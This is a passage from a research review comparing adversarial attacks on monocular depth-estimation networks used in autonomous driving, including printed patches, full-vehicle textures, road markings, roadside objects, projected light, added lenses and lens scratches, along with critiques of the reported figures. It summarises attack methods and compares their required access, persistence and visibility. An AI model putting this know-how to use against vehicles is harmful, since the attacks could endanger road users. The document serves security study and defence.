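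The new loss contributed far more to the depth error than the new shapes did. On Monodepth2, the squared term alone produced an error of 7.34 m, the exponential term alone 17.72 m, and both together 19.18 m. When the goal was to make the car look farther away, the best quadrilateral and rectangle both reached 19.18 m and the best circle 19.27 m. Shape mattered a little more when the goal was to blend the car into the background, with 9.54 m for the rectangle and about 11.7 m for the other two.

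These results also come from digitally edited images. Zhao and colleagues also photographed a car with a printed patch from 7 m away, alone and among other cars, and report depth errors above 7 m. If the setups are otherwise comparable, the patch was up to about 60% less effective in the real scene than in the edited image. They add that strong light, rain and snow weaken the patch's effect because the camera no longer records the pattern clearly.

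### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Attack | Test | Reported error | Averaged over | Change that counts as "affected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Edited images, car at 7 m | 6.31–16.84 m | Whole car | 10 m |
| Cheng and colleagues | Road, car at 7–10 m | 7.77 m | Whole car | – |
| APARATE (Guesmi and colleagues) | Edited images | Over 14 m | Target object | – |
| SSAP (Guesmi and colleagues) | Edited images | Over 0.5 | Detector's box around the object | 0.1 |
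| SAAM, untargeted (Guesmi and colleagues) | Edited indoor images | 0.41–0.62 | Patch only | 0.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Edited images | 19.18 m | Whole car | 0.01 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Printed patch, car at 7 m | Over 7 m | Whole car | – |

The values without a unit cannot be converted to meters. SSAP measures its error in disparity, which is proportional to 1/distance, scaled so that the nearest point in the image has the value 1 and the farthest 0. Suppose the nearest point is 5.6 m away and the farthest is practically at infinity. A car at 7 m then has a disparity of 0.8, and lowering that by 0.5 raises the car's estimated distance to 18.7 m. If the nearest point is 3.85 m away, the same car starts at 0.55, and the same change raises the estimate to 77 m.

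The shares of affected pixels are even less comparable. Cheng and colleagues count a pixel only if its depth changes by at least 10 m, so their 65% may well represent more damage than a 99% share that counts changes of 0.1 or more. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. Their text describes a change from the original depth, but their printed formula compares the attacked depth with the target. Their formula for depth error divides by the unattacked depth, which would give a ratio, but they report the error in meters.

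Zhao and colleagues ran the older attacks in their own setup on Monodepth2, where APARATE reached 16.68 m, Cheng and colleagues' patch 7.19 m and Yamanaka and colleagues' patch 1.45 m. This comparison is also uneven, because Yamanaka and colleagues had optimized their patches for two other networks and Cheng and colleagues' patch has to look like dirt. In the same test, Zhao and colleagues measured that Cheng and colleagues' patch affected 82.68% of the car, which contradicts their own statement that its effect is confined to the patch area.

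Results also vary for a single method. Cheng and colleagues' attack on Monodepth2 changed the estimated depth by 16.84 m in their main test, 12.84 m in a test of transfer between cars and 7.69 m in a test of style weights, all with a patch covering about one ninth of the vehicle's rear. The vehicle may not have been the same each time, but Cheng and colleagues do not explain the variation. A difference of a few meters between papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

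The two physical results, 7.77 m and above 7 m, are closer to each other and more relevant to a car on the road, but both come from a camera roughly straight behind the target. Cheng and colleagues' digital test allowed a sideways offset of 1 m, which is only about 8° at a distance of 7 m. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that flat patches affect only a small region and fail from other viewpoints. The objection about the small region is too strong for patches optimized over the whole car, but these tests do not rule out failure from other viewpoints.

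## Vehicle textures and generated objects against depth estimation

A flat patch on the back of a car is not visible to a camera beside the car, and it loses detail when viewed at an angle or from farther away. For a camera with a focal length of 720 px, a 50 cm patch is 51 px wide when viewed straight on from 7 m, about 26 px wide from 60° to the side at the same distance, and 24 px wide straight on from 15 m. Zheng and colleagues therefore cover the whole vehicle, so part of the pattern faces the camera from any side. They present their attack, 3D Depth Fool (3D2Fool), as the first to use a full vehicle texture against monocular depth estimation.

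### From a small tile to a painted car

A 3D car model usually comes with a UV map, which links each point on the body to a point in a flat texture image. Every vehicle has its own map, so a texture optimized through one map would be positioned differently on another vehicle. 3D2Fool instead optimizes a 128 × 128 px tile and repeats it over the body. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) had already used enlarged and repeated patterns to hide cars from object detectors.

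At each training step, the program randomly flips the tile or turns it by 90°, joins copies into a 768 × 768 px sheet, and cuts out a 512 × 512 px piece at a random position to use as the car's paint. Because the cut changes every time, any part of the tile can land on the trunk or a door. The tile therefore has to work in any position, which should also help it work on other vehicles.

A differentiable renderer draws the painted car, and a mask pastes it over the car in a background image from CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. The 8,400 training images show 210 places in four kinds of weather, with 10 camera positions for each combination. The camera is 3 to 15 m from the car, at any angle around it, and 0.5 to 2 m above the ground, according to the *Supplementary Material for Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024). The main loss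 is the one Cheng and colleagues used to make the whole car appear as far away as possible. Two other terms smooth the tile and keep its colors close to a set of 10.

The renderer does not simulate weather, so a dry, evenly lit car would appear on a rainy street. The program therefore brightens or darkens part of the car with a soft-edged mask to imitate glare or shadow. It also adds rain and fog noise based on the scene's depth map, then randomly varies properties such as brightness and contrast. The optimizer can compute gradients through all these steps.

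Repeating the tile increases the depth error more than simulating weather and lighting changes does. On Monodepth2, the error was 7.67 m with neither step, 8.15 m with only weather and lighting changes, 11.06 m with only tiling, and 12.75 m with both. The weather step should help most across different weather conditions, but Zheng and colleagues do not break these results down by weather.

### Depth error by angle, distance and weather

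For the main test, Unreal's own renderer drew four types of car with the finished textures. The table gives the results on Monodepth2.

| Texture on the whole car | Depth error | Share of the car's pixels that changed by at least 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.25 m | 1.9% |
| Random colors | 3.07 m | 7.6% |
| SAAM (Guesmi and colleagues) | 2.82 m | 3.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5.62 m | 19.4% |
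| Yamanaka and colleagues | 6.14 m | 22.3% |
| APARATE (Guesmi and colleagues) | 6.88 m | 26.5% |
| 3D2Fool | 12.75 m | 49.6% |

Zheng and colleagues define the depth error as the change from the unattacked car, so the first row should be zero. They don't explain why it isn't.

Zheng and colleagues retrained the four older attacks, which are flat patches, and spread them over the whole car. This gives every attack the same painted area, but it warps patterns designed for a flat surface, and Zheng and colleagues blame the warping for much of the weak performance. The table therefore shows that patch patterns work poorly when spread over a car, but not how a patch in its intended place performs from other angles. When Cheng and colleagues put patches on the backs of the three vehicles they had optimized them for, Monodepth2's estimate changed by 10.23 to 12.84 m, not far from 3D2Fool's average.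 Covering the whole car extends the attack to more viewpoints, but may not make it stronger from behind.

3D2Fool caused a depth error of more than 20 m at viewing angles of 60–120° and 230–300°, presumably the two sides of the car. The error was lower where the camera saw little of the texture or the body sloped steeply. If the test sampled all angles evenly and the overall average was 12.75 m, the error at the remaining angles averaged less than about 8.7 m. Those angles include the view from behind, which matters most to a following car.

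Most of the attacks worked well up to about 9 m and weakened with distance. Cheng and colleagues' pattern was relatively stable across distances, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its effect coming from its overall style. The tests stopped at 15 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about one second.

Weather made little difference to 3D2Fool. Compared with cloudy conditions, the depth error it caused was 3.9% lower in sunshine and 3.4% lower in rain, while the error caused by Yamanaka and colleagues' pattern fell by 19.1% and 6.7%. Fog increased the errors, probably because Monodepth2 already performs worse in fog without an attack. But the same four weather types appear in training and testing, so the test doesn't show how the texture performs in unfamiliar weather. It doesn't cover thick fog either, since the supplementary material gives a fog density of only 15 on CARLA's scale of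 0 to 100.

The same tile, resized, changed the estimated depth of a truck by 14.11 m, a bus by 15.07 m and a pedestrian by 8.37 m. The result depends heavily on the network. Robust-Depth, a model trained with simulated bad weather, changed its estimate for the cars by only 2.24 m.

Zheng and colleagues describe the car as vanishing from the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, object that pushing an entire object toward infinite depth leaves its outline visible, and a car-shaped hole in a nearby road still shows that something is there. Their texture attacks networks that estimate depth from two cameras. It is designed to match the lower part of the car to the nearby road and the upper part to the more distant background. In CARLA, the share of the car's pixels that stood out from their surroundings fell from 57–79% to 6–8% across five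 stereo networks. A monocular attack could have the same goal, but this study didn't test one.

### Rendered cars, model cars and real cars

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed the texture, stuck it on a 1:24 model of a Tesla Model Y and took 300 photographs with a phone. Monodepth2's depth error was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors, compared with 1.05 m and 1.22 m for an untreated model. The abstract's claim of an error of over 10 m on "physical vehicle models" is based on these results.

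A 1:24 car is only about 20 cm long. At 29 cm from the lens, it appears as large as a real car at 7 m, and a single image doesn't determine the scale. The 10 m figure is therefore a change in the network's output, as if the toy were a full-size car, not an error in a measured distance. The experiment does show that the pattern still works when printed, placed on a curved surface and photographed with a real camera. It didn't include a moving car, reflections from full-size panels, or a camera looking through many meters of rain or haze. It also didn't include a randomly colored model car, although random colors alone caused an error of 3.07 m in the simulator.

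How well a texture hides a vehicle from an object detector can depend greatly on the renderer. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) re-rendered textures from earlier attacks in Unreal. One texture, FCA, had lowered a detector's average precision, a score that reaches 100% for perfect detection, to 52.05% in its original renderer. In Unreal the score rose to 92.28%, close to the 99.57% for a normal car, because light reflections that the original renderer could not reproduce mostly hid the pattern.

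3D2Fool uses the same neural mesh renderer during optimization as FCA did. Its simulated results are more credible than FCA's original ones because Zheng and colleagues tested the finished texture in a different renderer, Unreal, where it still worked. Moving from Unreal to a real camera introduces what *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls the perception gap, the failure of simulated sensors to reproduce real ones accurately.

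Most of the physical evidence for textures comes from scale-model cars. The stereo attack used a 1:30 printed sedan, and Suryanto and colleagues used 1:10 cars. *RAUCA* (2024) and *CNCA* (2024), also attacks on detectors, used 1:12 cars, and *RAUCA* included photographs taken in real fog. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) collected 4,032 photographs in sunlight, shadow and darkness, but from only 5 and 10 cm away. At 1:12 scale, this corresponds to 0.6 and 1.2 m, far closer than a driver would normally follow. The flat patch by Cheng and colleagues has stronger real-world support than 3D2Fool because they drove behind a full-size car carrying it.

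### Objects made by an image generator

Another approach adds ordinary-looking objects elsewhere in the scene and leaves the target unchanged. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, generate these objects with a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model needs no additional training for the attack.

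The attack first searches for where an object would have the most influence. It divides the image into regions, excluding the target. In each region, it adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to change the target's estimated depth as much as possible, then ranks the regions by the resulting change. The procedure as printed starts from an unaltered image, where this measure has no usable gradient, so the actual code presumably adds a little noise first. The attack uses up to four of the top regions.

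A vision-language model then suggests a plausible object for each place, such as a traffic cone, and the diffusion model adds it. At every step, the program predicts the finished picture from the noisy one, runs the depth network on that prediction, and computes a change δ to the noisy picture that would move the target's estimated depth toward twice its original value. Adding δ directly tends to produce strange textures, because the generator was not trained on images like that.

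Jacobian-vector-product guidance filters δ through the generator's own network. This network, s, takes a noisy picture z and estimates which direction leads to more realistic pictures. Its Jacobian J describes how that estimate responds to small changes in z. Chen and colleagues found that a change along the direction with the strongest response kept the objects coherent, while a change along the one with the weakest response produced meaningless patterns. They therefore replace δ with J·δ. For example, if δ has two equal parts, and J multiplies one by 3 and the other by 0.1, the second nearly disappears. The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute, but

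J·δ ≈ s(z) − s(z − δ),

so the program only has to run the network once more on a slightly altered picture.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 459 KITTI scenes with vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and other roadside objects as targets. The table gives the average increase in the target's estimated depth. The comparison attack, AdvRM, uses a patch on the road.

| Depth network | AdvRM | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
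|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 31% | 17% | 32% | 59% |
| DepthHints | 21% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| ManyDepth | 12% | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| MonoDEVSNet | 22% | 14% | 28% | 52% |
| Depth Anything | 4% | 12% | 18% | 29% |

With four objects the average increase is 46%, which would make a target at 20 m appear 29.2 m away. The method consistently outperforms the AdvRM road patch only with two or more objects. A single object does worse than the patch on three of the five networks, although Chen and colleagues say their method is consistently better.

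The attack's effect depends on both where the objects are placed and how they are generated. On Monodepth2, four objects raised the estimated depth by 59% in the selected regions but by only 12% in randomly chosen ones. Four ordinary objects, generated without the depth network's gradients and placed in sensitive regions, lowered it by 4%.

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues printed one object per scene and photographed it with a camera on an experimental vehicle at a test site. A manhole cover raised a cyclist's estimated depth by 18%, a traffic cone raised a pedestrian's by 42%, and a pile of leaves raised a vehicle's by 11%. The corresponding digital values were 21%, 55% and 14%, so the attack lost between about a seventh and a quarter of its effect. This comparison is more direct than the one for 3D2Fool, whose simulated and physical figures come from different cars and views,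 but it covers only three scenes and one network. Chen and colleagues suggest that pedestrians are easier to attack because networks have weaker priors about their shape, but each target had a different object beside it, so the object could equally explain the difference.

The method also optimizes each object for one image and, unlike 3D2Fool, doesn't sample other camera positions. The physical results are not broken down by angle or distance. The camera's position changes continuously as a car approaches a printed cone, and it is unknown how long the effect would last.

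Both attacks require the depth network's weights, and both papers leave black-box attacks to future work. *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, IEEE International Conference on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, 2025) addresses that case. Its subtitle describes a black-box 3D physical attack for autonomous driving.

### Covering more surface without being noticed

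A texture over the whole car works from more directions than a patch, but it is also much more visible. Zheng and colleagues use smoothness and color terms to make the tile look more natural. The color limit weakened the attack only slightly, reducing the depth error from 13.04 to 12.75 m. However, a bold pattern repeated over an entire car is still conspicuous, and they didn't ask viewers how noticeable it was.

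Suryanto and colleagues found a larger trade-off when attacking detectors. Pulling the texture's colors toward those of the background raised the detector's average precision from 20.21% to 28.22%, making the car easier to detect. They describe their pattern as similar to graffiti and concede that it is still abstract. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) produces less conspicuous camouflage by editing photographs of vehicles, but it loses the main advantage of a texture because it doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

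Chen and colleagues measure stealth with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a text description. Their objects scored 22.0 to 22.3, while objects made with three other ways of guiding the generator scored 21.0 to 21.7. This suggests that their generated pile of leaves looks a little more like leaves, but it does not show that people would overlook the pile. They report no scores for real objects or for generated objects without an attack.

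It is also unclear how much being noticed would hinder an attacker. Suryanto and colleagues point out that painting a car with such a pattern can be legal, and another driver has no obvious way to tell it from a decorative wrap.

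## Road patches, projected light and lens damage against depth estimation

An attack that uses a pattern printed on an obstacle requires access to that obstacle and ends when the obstacle moves away. An attacker can avoid both limits by changing the road, nearby objects, the light or the camera instead.

### A patch on the road

*Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvRM, the road patch that Chen and colleagues later compared with their generated objects. Liu, Wu and colleagues first looked for the pixels that most influence an obstacle's estimated depth. For eight networks, they averaged the estimated depth over a chosen image region and computed how strongly each pixel affected that average. The most influential pixels consistently included some on the road near the region, even when the region didn't touch the road.

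This fits the networks' reliance on ground contact. Liu and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that a lane has the same real width everywhere, so its width in the image at the obstacle's base indicates the obstacle's scale. A patch just below the obstacle disturbs both cues, so the attack doesn't show which one matters.

The loss splits the obstacle's pixels into those whose estimated depth has grown by more than the average and those whose depth has grown by less. The second group counts double, which makes the whole obstacle appear farther away instead of only its lower edge. Other terms make the patch look like a road marking and keep the estimated depth of the road unchanged. During optimization, the program pastes different cars, pedestrians and roadblocks behind the patch, so the pattern doesn't depend on one obstacle.

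The main test used 100 KITTI scenes and 60 obstacle images that were not used in the optimization. Each obstacle stood about 12 m from the camera, at the far edge of the patch. The patch was as wide as the lane and roughly 4.5 m long, which is nearly 16 m² in a 3.5 m lane. The table gives the average increase in the obstacle's estimated depth, next to Chen and colleagues' results with the same attack.

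| Network | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 449% | – |
| Monodepth2 | 249% | 31% |
| AdaBins | 183% | – |
| DepthHints | 112% | 21% |
| ManyDepth | 92% | 12% |
| Depth Anything | 50% | 4% |
| GLPN | 40% | – |
| MiDaS | 31% | – |

Liu and colleagues report an average increase in estimated depth of 151% across eight networks and conclude that an obstacle at 12 m would appear to be at 30 m. DPT's result raises this average considerably, and the median increase of about 102% would put the obstacle at 24 m. Both conversions assume that a network's output is proportional to distance. But Liu and colleagues state that all eight networks output relative depth, and if that output includes an unknown added constant, a percentage change in it can't be converted to meters.

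The much smaller increases in the last column probably reflect a harder test. Chen and colleagues attacked targets that were already in the KITTI images, while Liu and colleagues pasted each obstacle right against the patch. Liu and colleagues also don't describe adding shadows under the pasted obstacles. MonoDepth depends on shadows, so obstacles without them may be easier to attack than real ones.

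The patch's effect depends heavily on its position. On Monodepth2, the road patch raised the obstacle's estimated depth by 187% to 316%. A patch of similar size raised it by 27% to 51% when placed above the obstacle, and by 21% to 43% when placed beside it, like a billboard. When Liu and colleagues moved the obstacle up to 20 px higher in the image, a gap of about 4 m on the road, the attack weakened on MiDaS and Depth Anything but remained effective on GLPN. The claim that the patch affects any obstacle in the lane therefore applies best to obstacles just beyond the patch.

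Patches optimized for one type of obstacle usually worked on the others too. A patch optimized only for pedestrians raised Monodepth2's depth estimate by 131% for cars and 263% for roadblocks, but it had almost no effect on GLPN's estimates for either. In a scene with three pedestrians, the road patch raised their estimated depth by 242%, while the patch by Cheng and colleagues, which has to be placed on the obstacle, raised it by only 14%.

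The attack requires the network's weights, and patches optimized on one network had almost no effect on another (changes of −7% to 1%). The physical test used a printed road and a model car at a scale of about 1:50. Monodepth2's depth estimate for the car slightly more than doubled over a range of distances equivalent to 3 m. A full-size patch would also have to withstand tires and dirt, and work when a real camera views it at a shallow angle. Random masking during optimization imitates leaves and plastic bags on the patch, which covers only some of these conditions.

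Road patches can also make networks predict nearby obstacles that don't exist. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues did this with patches disguised as manhole covers, which produced a relative depth error of 43%.

### Perspective hijacking with ordinary objects

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) place an ordinary ladder, flag or clump of grass near the road. Instead of optimizing a pattern, they optimize only which object to use, where it stands and how it is turned. They call this perspective hijacking because the object interferes with the lines, textures and boundaries a network uses to infer how far apart things are.

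They describe two effects, which they identified by examining the results afterward. An object that resembles the target can lead the network to treat the two as neighbors. In one example, a ladder caused the network to place a distant tree at almost the same depth as the ladder. An object can also hide a boundary that the network needs. In a real scene, a warning sign covered the base of a tree, and the network merged the tree with others farther away. This second effect resembles that of the road patch, since the sign hides the point where the target meets the ground.

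The attack needs no gradients. It finds sensitive places by deleting parts of the image one at a time, filling them in with plausible background and measuring how much the target's estimated depth changes. It keeps only the places where an object could stand without blocking traffic, then renders the object there with matching sunlight and shadows and runs the depth network on the result. Particle swarm optimization improves the placement by moving a group of trial placements toward the best ones found so far. The program scores each trial on 25 images, which combine five consecutive frames with five lighting conditions.

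Objects rendered into 500 KITTI scenes changed the target's estimated depth by an average of 14.75 m. Trees were the easiest targets, with a median change of 19.68 m, compared with 11.18 m for vehicles and 10.15 m for traffic signs. Long, thin objects were the most effective. Flags caused a median change of 25.77 m and barrier poles 21.10 m, while roadblocks caused only 4.21 m. Size alone mattered little, as a 0.2 m² pole caused a larger change than a 1.4 m² garbage bin.

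The averages are hard to interpret, though. The score adds up changes in either direction, so the attacker can't choose whether the target appears nearer or farther. Zheng, Hu and colleagues don't relate the changes to the targets' distances, and a 15 m change matters much less for a tree 60 m away than for a car 15 m away. They also count every pixel of the original target region, including any that the new object covers, where a smaller depth is correct. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary objects without such a search for position and angle, and these barely changed Monodepth2's average estimate.

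The placement tolerates some movement of the car. When the search included several frames, the median change in estimated depth stayed above 10 m two frames before and after the intended one. When the search didn't include them, the change fell below 4 m. At 25 m/s and 10 frames per second, a car travels 5 m in two frames. The effect varied little when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but at 40 m the median change was as low as 3 m. The attack worked about equally well from 100 to 1,000 lux, a range that doesn't include bright daylight.

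Unlike the road patch, π-Jack transferred between networks. The effect of placements optimized on Monodepth2 was on average 2 m smaller on DepthHints and 3 m smaller on ManyDepth. All three are self-supervised models from closely related work, so the result doesn't show transfer to a foundation depth model.

The physical test is unusually large for this field. Zheng, Hu and colleagues set up 200 real scenes at test sites and on closed roads and recorded them with an Audi Q7's factory-installed front camera. The average change was 10.14 m, about 31% less than with rendered objects, and the same kinds of targets and objects gave the largest changes. These results are good evidence that the effect doesn't come from the rendering.

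### Projected light and physics-in-the-loop optimization

A projector can put a pattern on an object without touching it. In *DepthCloak*, Wen, Yan and colleagues (2024) projected patches onto vehicles and simplified them to gray patterns, because a camera blurs or misses fine projected detail. Unlike paint, projected light can brighten a surface but never darken it, and the surface's own color always shows through.

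Daimo and Ono designed the patterns for an earlier projection attack in a simulator, and the patterns worked less well in reality. A simulator would have to reproduce how the surface reflects light, how the room's ambient light affects the scene and how the camera responds. An optimizer can't compute gradients through the real equipment instead, because a physical projector, wall and camera don't provide the derivatives needed for backpropagation.

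Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, therefore test every candidate on the real equipment. In each round, the program draws about 30 patterns from a normal distribution, projects them one after another and photographs the scene each time. The depth network processes each photograph, and the pattern's score is

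Σ |estimated depth − target depth|,

summed over the object's surface. The target is the depth map of the same scene without the object, so the best pattern makes the object vanish into the background. The program then shifts the distribution toward the patterns with the best scores and starts the next round. The search resembles the one for the infrared lights against optical flow, but it controls thousands of color values instead of nine lamps.

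The tests used a model room at 1:12 scale. In simulation, an attack on an older indoor depth network erased the right half of a locker, but the same pattern had a much weaker effect in the model room. Optimizing the pattern with the real projector and camera made the effect there comparable to the simulated one. The left half of a gas stove also disappeared from the depth map, as did all of a sofa except one armrest that the light didn't reach.

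The small version of Depth Anything V2 was also vulnerable. Kusakabe and colleagues measure how much of the depth difference between an object and its background remains, from 1 for a fully visible object to 0 for one that has vanished. The locker's score fell to 0.312, and the estimated surface reached back to the wall except at the locker's edges. They didn't test plain white light of the same brightness, but the simulator's pattern is a partial control because it also lit the object and removed less of it from the depth estimate.

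The search is slow, and its result is specific to one scene. The attack on Depth Anything V2 ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 candidates, or 54,400 photographs. It needed the network's depth map for each photograph, but not the network's weights. An attacker could hardly run this search on a passing car, but could rehearse on a copy of the scene and the network. Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the final pattern is plainly visible, and they did not test a moving camera or an outdoor scene.

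### Added lenses

A change to the camera itself affects every scene the camera records. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, place a small extra lens about 5 cm in front of it. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, while a convex lens does the opposite. For a distant object, the thin-lens equation gives a change in image size of

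M = f/(f − d),

where d is the gap between the lenses and f is the focal length of the added lens, negative for a concave one. With f = −50 cm and d = 5 cm, M is 0.91, so a car at 20 m looks as large as one at 22 m. A convex lens of 50 cm makes M equal to 1.11 and puts the car at 18 m. A stronger lens has a larger effect but blurs the picture more, and Zhou and colleagues include this blur when choosing the focal length.

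This is optically close to the digital zoom that Noor and Arifin tested, so the attack can't be detected from a mismatch between the object's size and where it touches the ground. Giving the network the camera's focal length wouldn't help either, because that value no longer matches the actual optics.

The attacker needs brief access to the parked car but no knowledge of the depth network. Zhou and colleagues tested three networks with a smartphone camera and a prototype vehicle and report average "error rates" of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates seem to measure how far the result missed the intended depth, rather than how much the depth changed, because they count a lower rate as an improvement for a targeted attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* puts the depth shift in their physical tests at 2.7 m.

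### Scratches that act only under bright light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, by He, Zhuang and colleagues, presents SLASH, an attack that damages the camera's optics instead of adding to them. It uses one or a few fine scratches on the lens or its protective cover. The picture looks normal in diffuse light, but when a headlight or a sharp reflection shines through the scratched area, the scratch scatters the light into a bright streak. The streak can fall across the car whose distance the network is estimating.

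Their optical model describes each scratch as a straight line with two parameters, its angle and its offset from the center. It projects this line onto the image and centers the streak on the point of the line closest to the light source. Suppose the projected line runs vertically through column 800 and a headlight appears at column 860, row 500. The streak is centered at column 800, row 500, and runs along the line. If the headlight moves down 20 px, so does the streak. The streak weakens as the light gets farther from the line.

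The streak is long because the scratch is so close to the lens that it is out of focus, and each point on it spreads into a large blur spot. For an 8.5 mm lens at f/2.8, focused at 3 m, with the scratch 13 mm in front, the model's formula gives a spot about 2 mm wide on the sensor. If the scratch is 20 mm away instead, the spot is about 35% smaller, so the attacker needs to know this distance fairly accurately.

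The main tests use two scratches, which leaves four numbers to optimize. A gradient-free search tries 100 combinations of these numbers and renders the resulting streaks on 3 to 20 frames of the same vehicle. It keeps the pair of scratches that moves the vehicle's average estimated depth most in the chosen direction. The scratches can't change from frame to frame, because a real scratch is permanent.

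He and colleagues tested this on 892 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset with laser-measured distances. The table gives errors and changes as percentages of the true distance.

| Network and time | Error without scratches | Change from random scratches | Change when aimed closer | Change when aimed farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, day | +9.6% | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| Monodepth2, night | −11.2% | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
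| md4all, day | +6.6% | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all, night | +13.9% | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth, day | −0.4% | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth, night | +2.9% | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The 32% shift on md4all is the change in the network's output. The resulting error is smaller because the network already overestimates distances by 14% at night, so the attack makes the car appear 19% too close. The error is larger on Monodepth2, where the attack adds to an existing underestimate and a car at 20 m appears at about 12 m. On DCPI-Depth at night, the combined error is a 39% overestimate, which would put the same car at nearly 28 m.

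The results on new scenes matter more because an attacker has to scratch the cover before meeting the target. In new scenes, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, provided the vehicle appeared at a similar distance and angle. Scratches that were 5° off still kept at least 76% of their effect. The attack can transfer to another depth network, but the result is hard to control. Transferred scratches made cars look farther away to DCPI-Depth and mostly closer to Monodepth2, so the direction of the error depended more on the victim network than on the attacker's aim.

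For the physical test, He and colleagues recorded an approaching SUV with two stacked cameras, one behind a clean cover and the other behind a scratched one. They optimized the scratches on nuScenes and used no data from the test site. The effect was strongest when the car was 15 to 30 m away. In the strongest daytime case, md4all's depth estimate rose from about 20 m to 26 m. At night, with the same cover and the car's lights off, the estimate changed by only 0.1%, so the effect depends on light. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

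A second camera doesn't necessarily protect the system. When one lens of a commercial stereo camera was behind a scratched cover, the depth map showed a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away. The attack fails when streaks from many other lights cover the target. He and colleagues didn't test cameras behind a windshield, where the glass is farther from the lens and has its own curvature and coatings. SLASH also shifts the output of 3D object detectors, though by less.

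### Access, persistence and visibility

| Attack | Access to the network | Physical access | Duration | Visibility | Dependence on light or viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch | Weights | Road surface | Until it wears off or someone removes it | Large road marking | Strongest for obstacles just beyond the patch |
| π-Jack | Depth maps from the victim or a similar network | Roadside | Until someone moves the object | Ordinary object | Strongest within 20 m, along a short stretch of road |
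| Projected light | Depth maps for thousands of trials | None to the object, but a clear line to it | While the projector runs | Bright pattern | One fixed camera and scene tested |
| Added lens | None | Victim's camera | Until someone removes the lens | Visible attachment | Needs no special light |
| Scratches | Depth estimates from a similar network | Victim's camera | Until someone replaces the damaged part | Fine scratch, occasional streak | Bright light near the target, familiar distance and angle |

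The road patch and π-Jack can affect every passing car whose network is vulnerable, while an added lens or a scratch affects one car wherever it goes. The road patch has the largest reported effect, but it requires the most knowledge of the network and has the weakest physical evidence. An added lens requires the least knowledge, but anyone who looks at the camera can find it. A scratch looks like ordinary wear, but the attacker must wait for the right light and viewing angle.

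He et al. compare the depth shifts in their physical tests, 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night, with the roughly 10 m of π-Jack, but caution that such figures give only the order of magnitude. The π-Jack average includes roadside trees and buildings, while the scratches shifted the estimate for an approaching car about 20 m away, where a smaller shift could matter more for braking.

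## Which depth estimators are easier to attack

Several papers tested the same attack on more than one depth network, which allows a comparison of the networks. If the training method mattered, networks trained on measured distances should react differently from self-supervised ones.

Most of the tested networks are self-supervised. Cheng and colleagues chose three such networks because developers can train them without expensive laser scanners, and because Tesla has said it uses one. *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020), an early comparison, also covered only self-supervised networks. The list of successful attacks on these networks is therefore long partly because researchers have attacked them so often.

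### Early targeted perturbations

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, studied which false depth maps an attacker can produce by slightly changing every pixel. They chose a target depth map and took 500 gradient steps to bring the network's output closer to it. No color value could change by more than 0.02, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels. Most experiments used 200 KITTI scenes and a version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs, because it outputs depth in meters.

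Within this limit, the attack made the whole scene appear 10% nearer or farther, with an error of less than about 0.5%. It also reached changes of 30% with little error. Mirroring the depth map from left to right required about twice as much total change to the image as scaling it by 10%. The attack also gave a street with cars the depth map of an open road, and made single pedestrians and cyclists disappear. It could remove a person even by altering only pixels outside that person. The later road patches and roadside objects also exploit this effect.

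Attempts to turn Monodepth2's depth map upside down mostly failed, with an error of about 15% even at the largest perturbation. The reason seems to be a bias toward small depths in the lower half of the image. When Wong and colleagues gave the network an upside-down photograph, it still estimated small depths there, although that half now showed the sky. For VNL, a supervised network trained on indoor images, the depth map was easier to turn upside down than to mirror. Monodepth2's resistance to this attack therefore probably comes from training on driving images, in which the road is always at the bottom, rather than from general robustness.

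The perturbations did not transfer from one network to another. However, a perturbation optimized on several networks together fooled all of them about equally well, so an attacker who can narrow the victim down to a few known networks doesn't need to know which one it is. Yamanaka and colleagues optimized a patch on both of their networks, and it worked on both, though less well on the supervised one. A patch optimized only on the supervised network had little effect on the other, although it looked much like the first patch.

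### Self-supervised networks under the same attack

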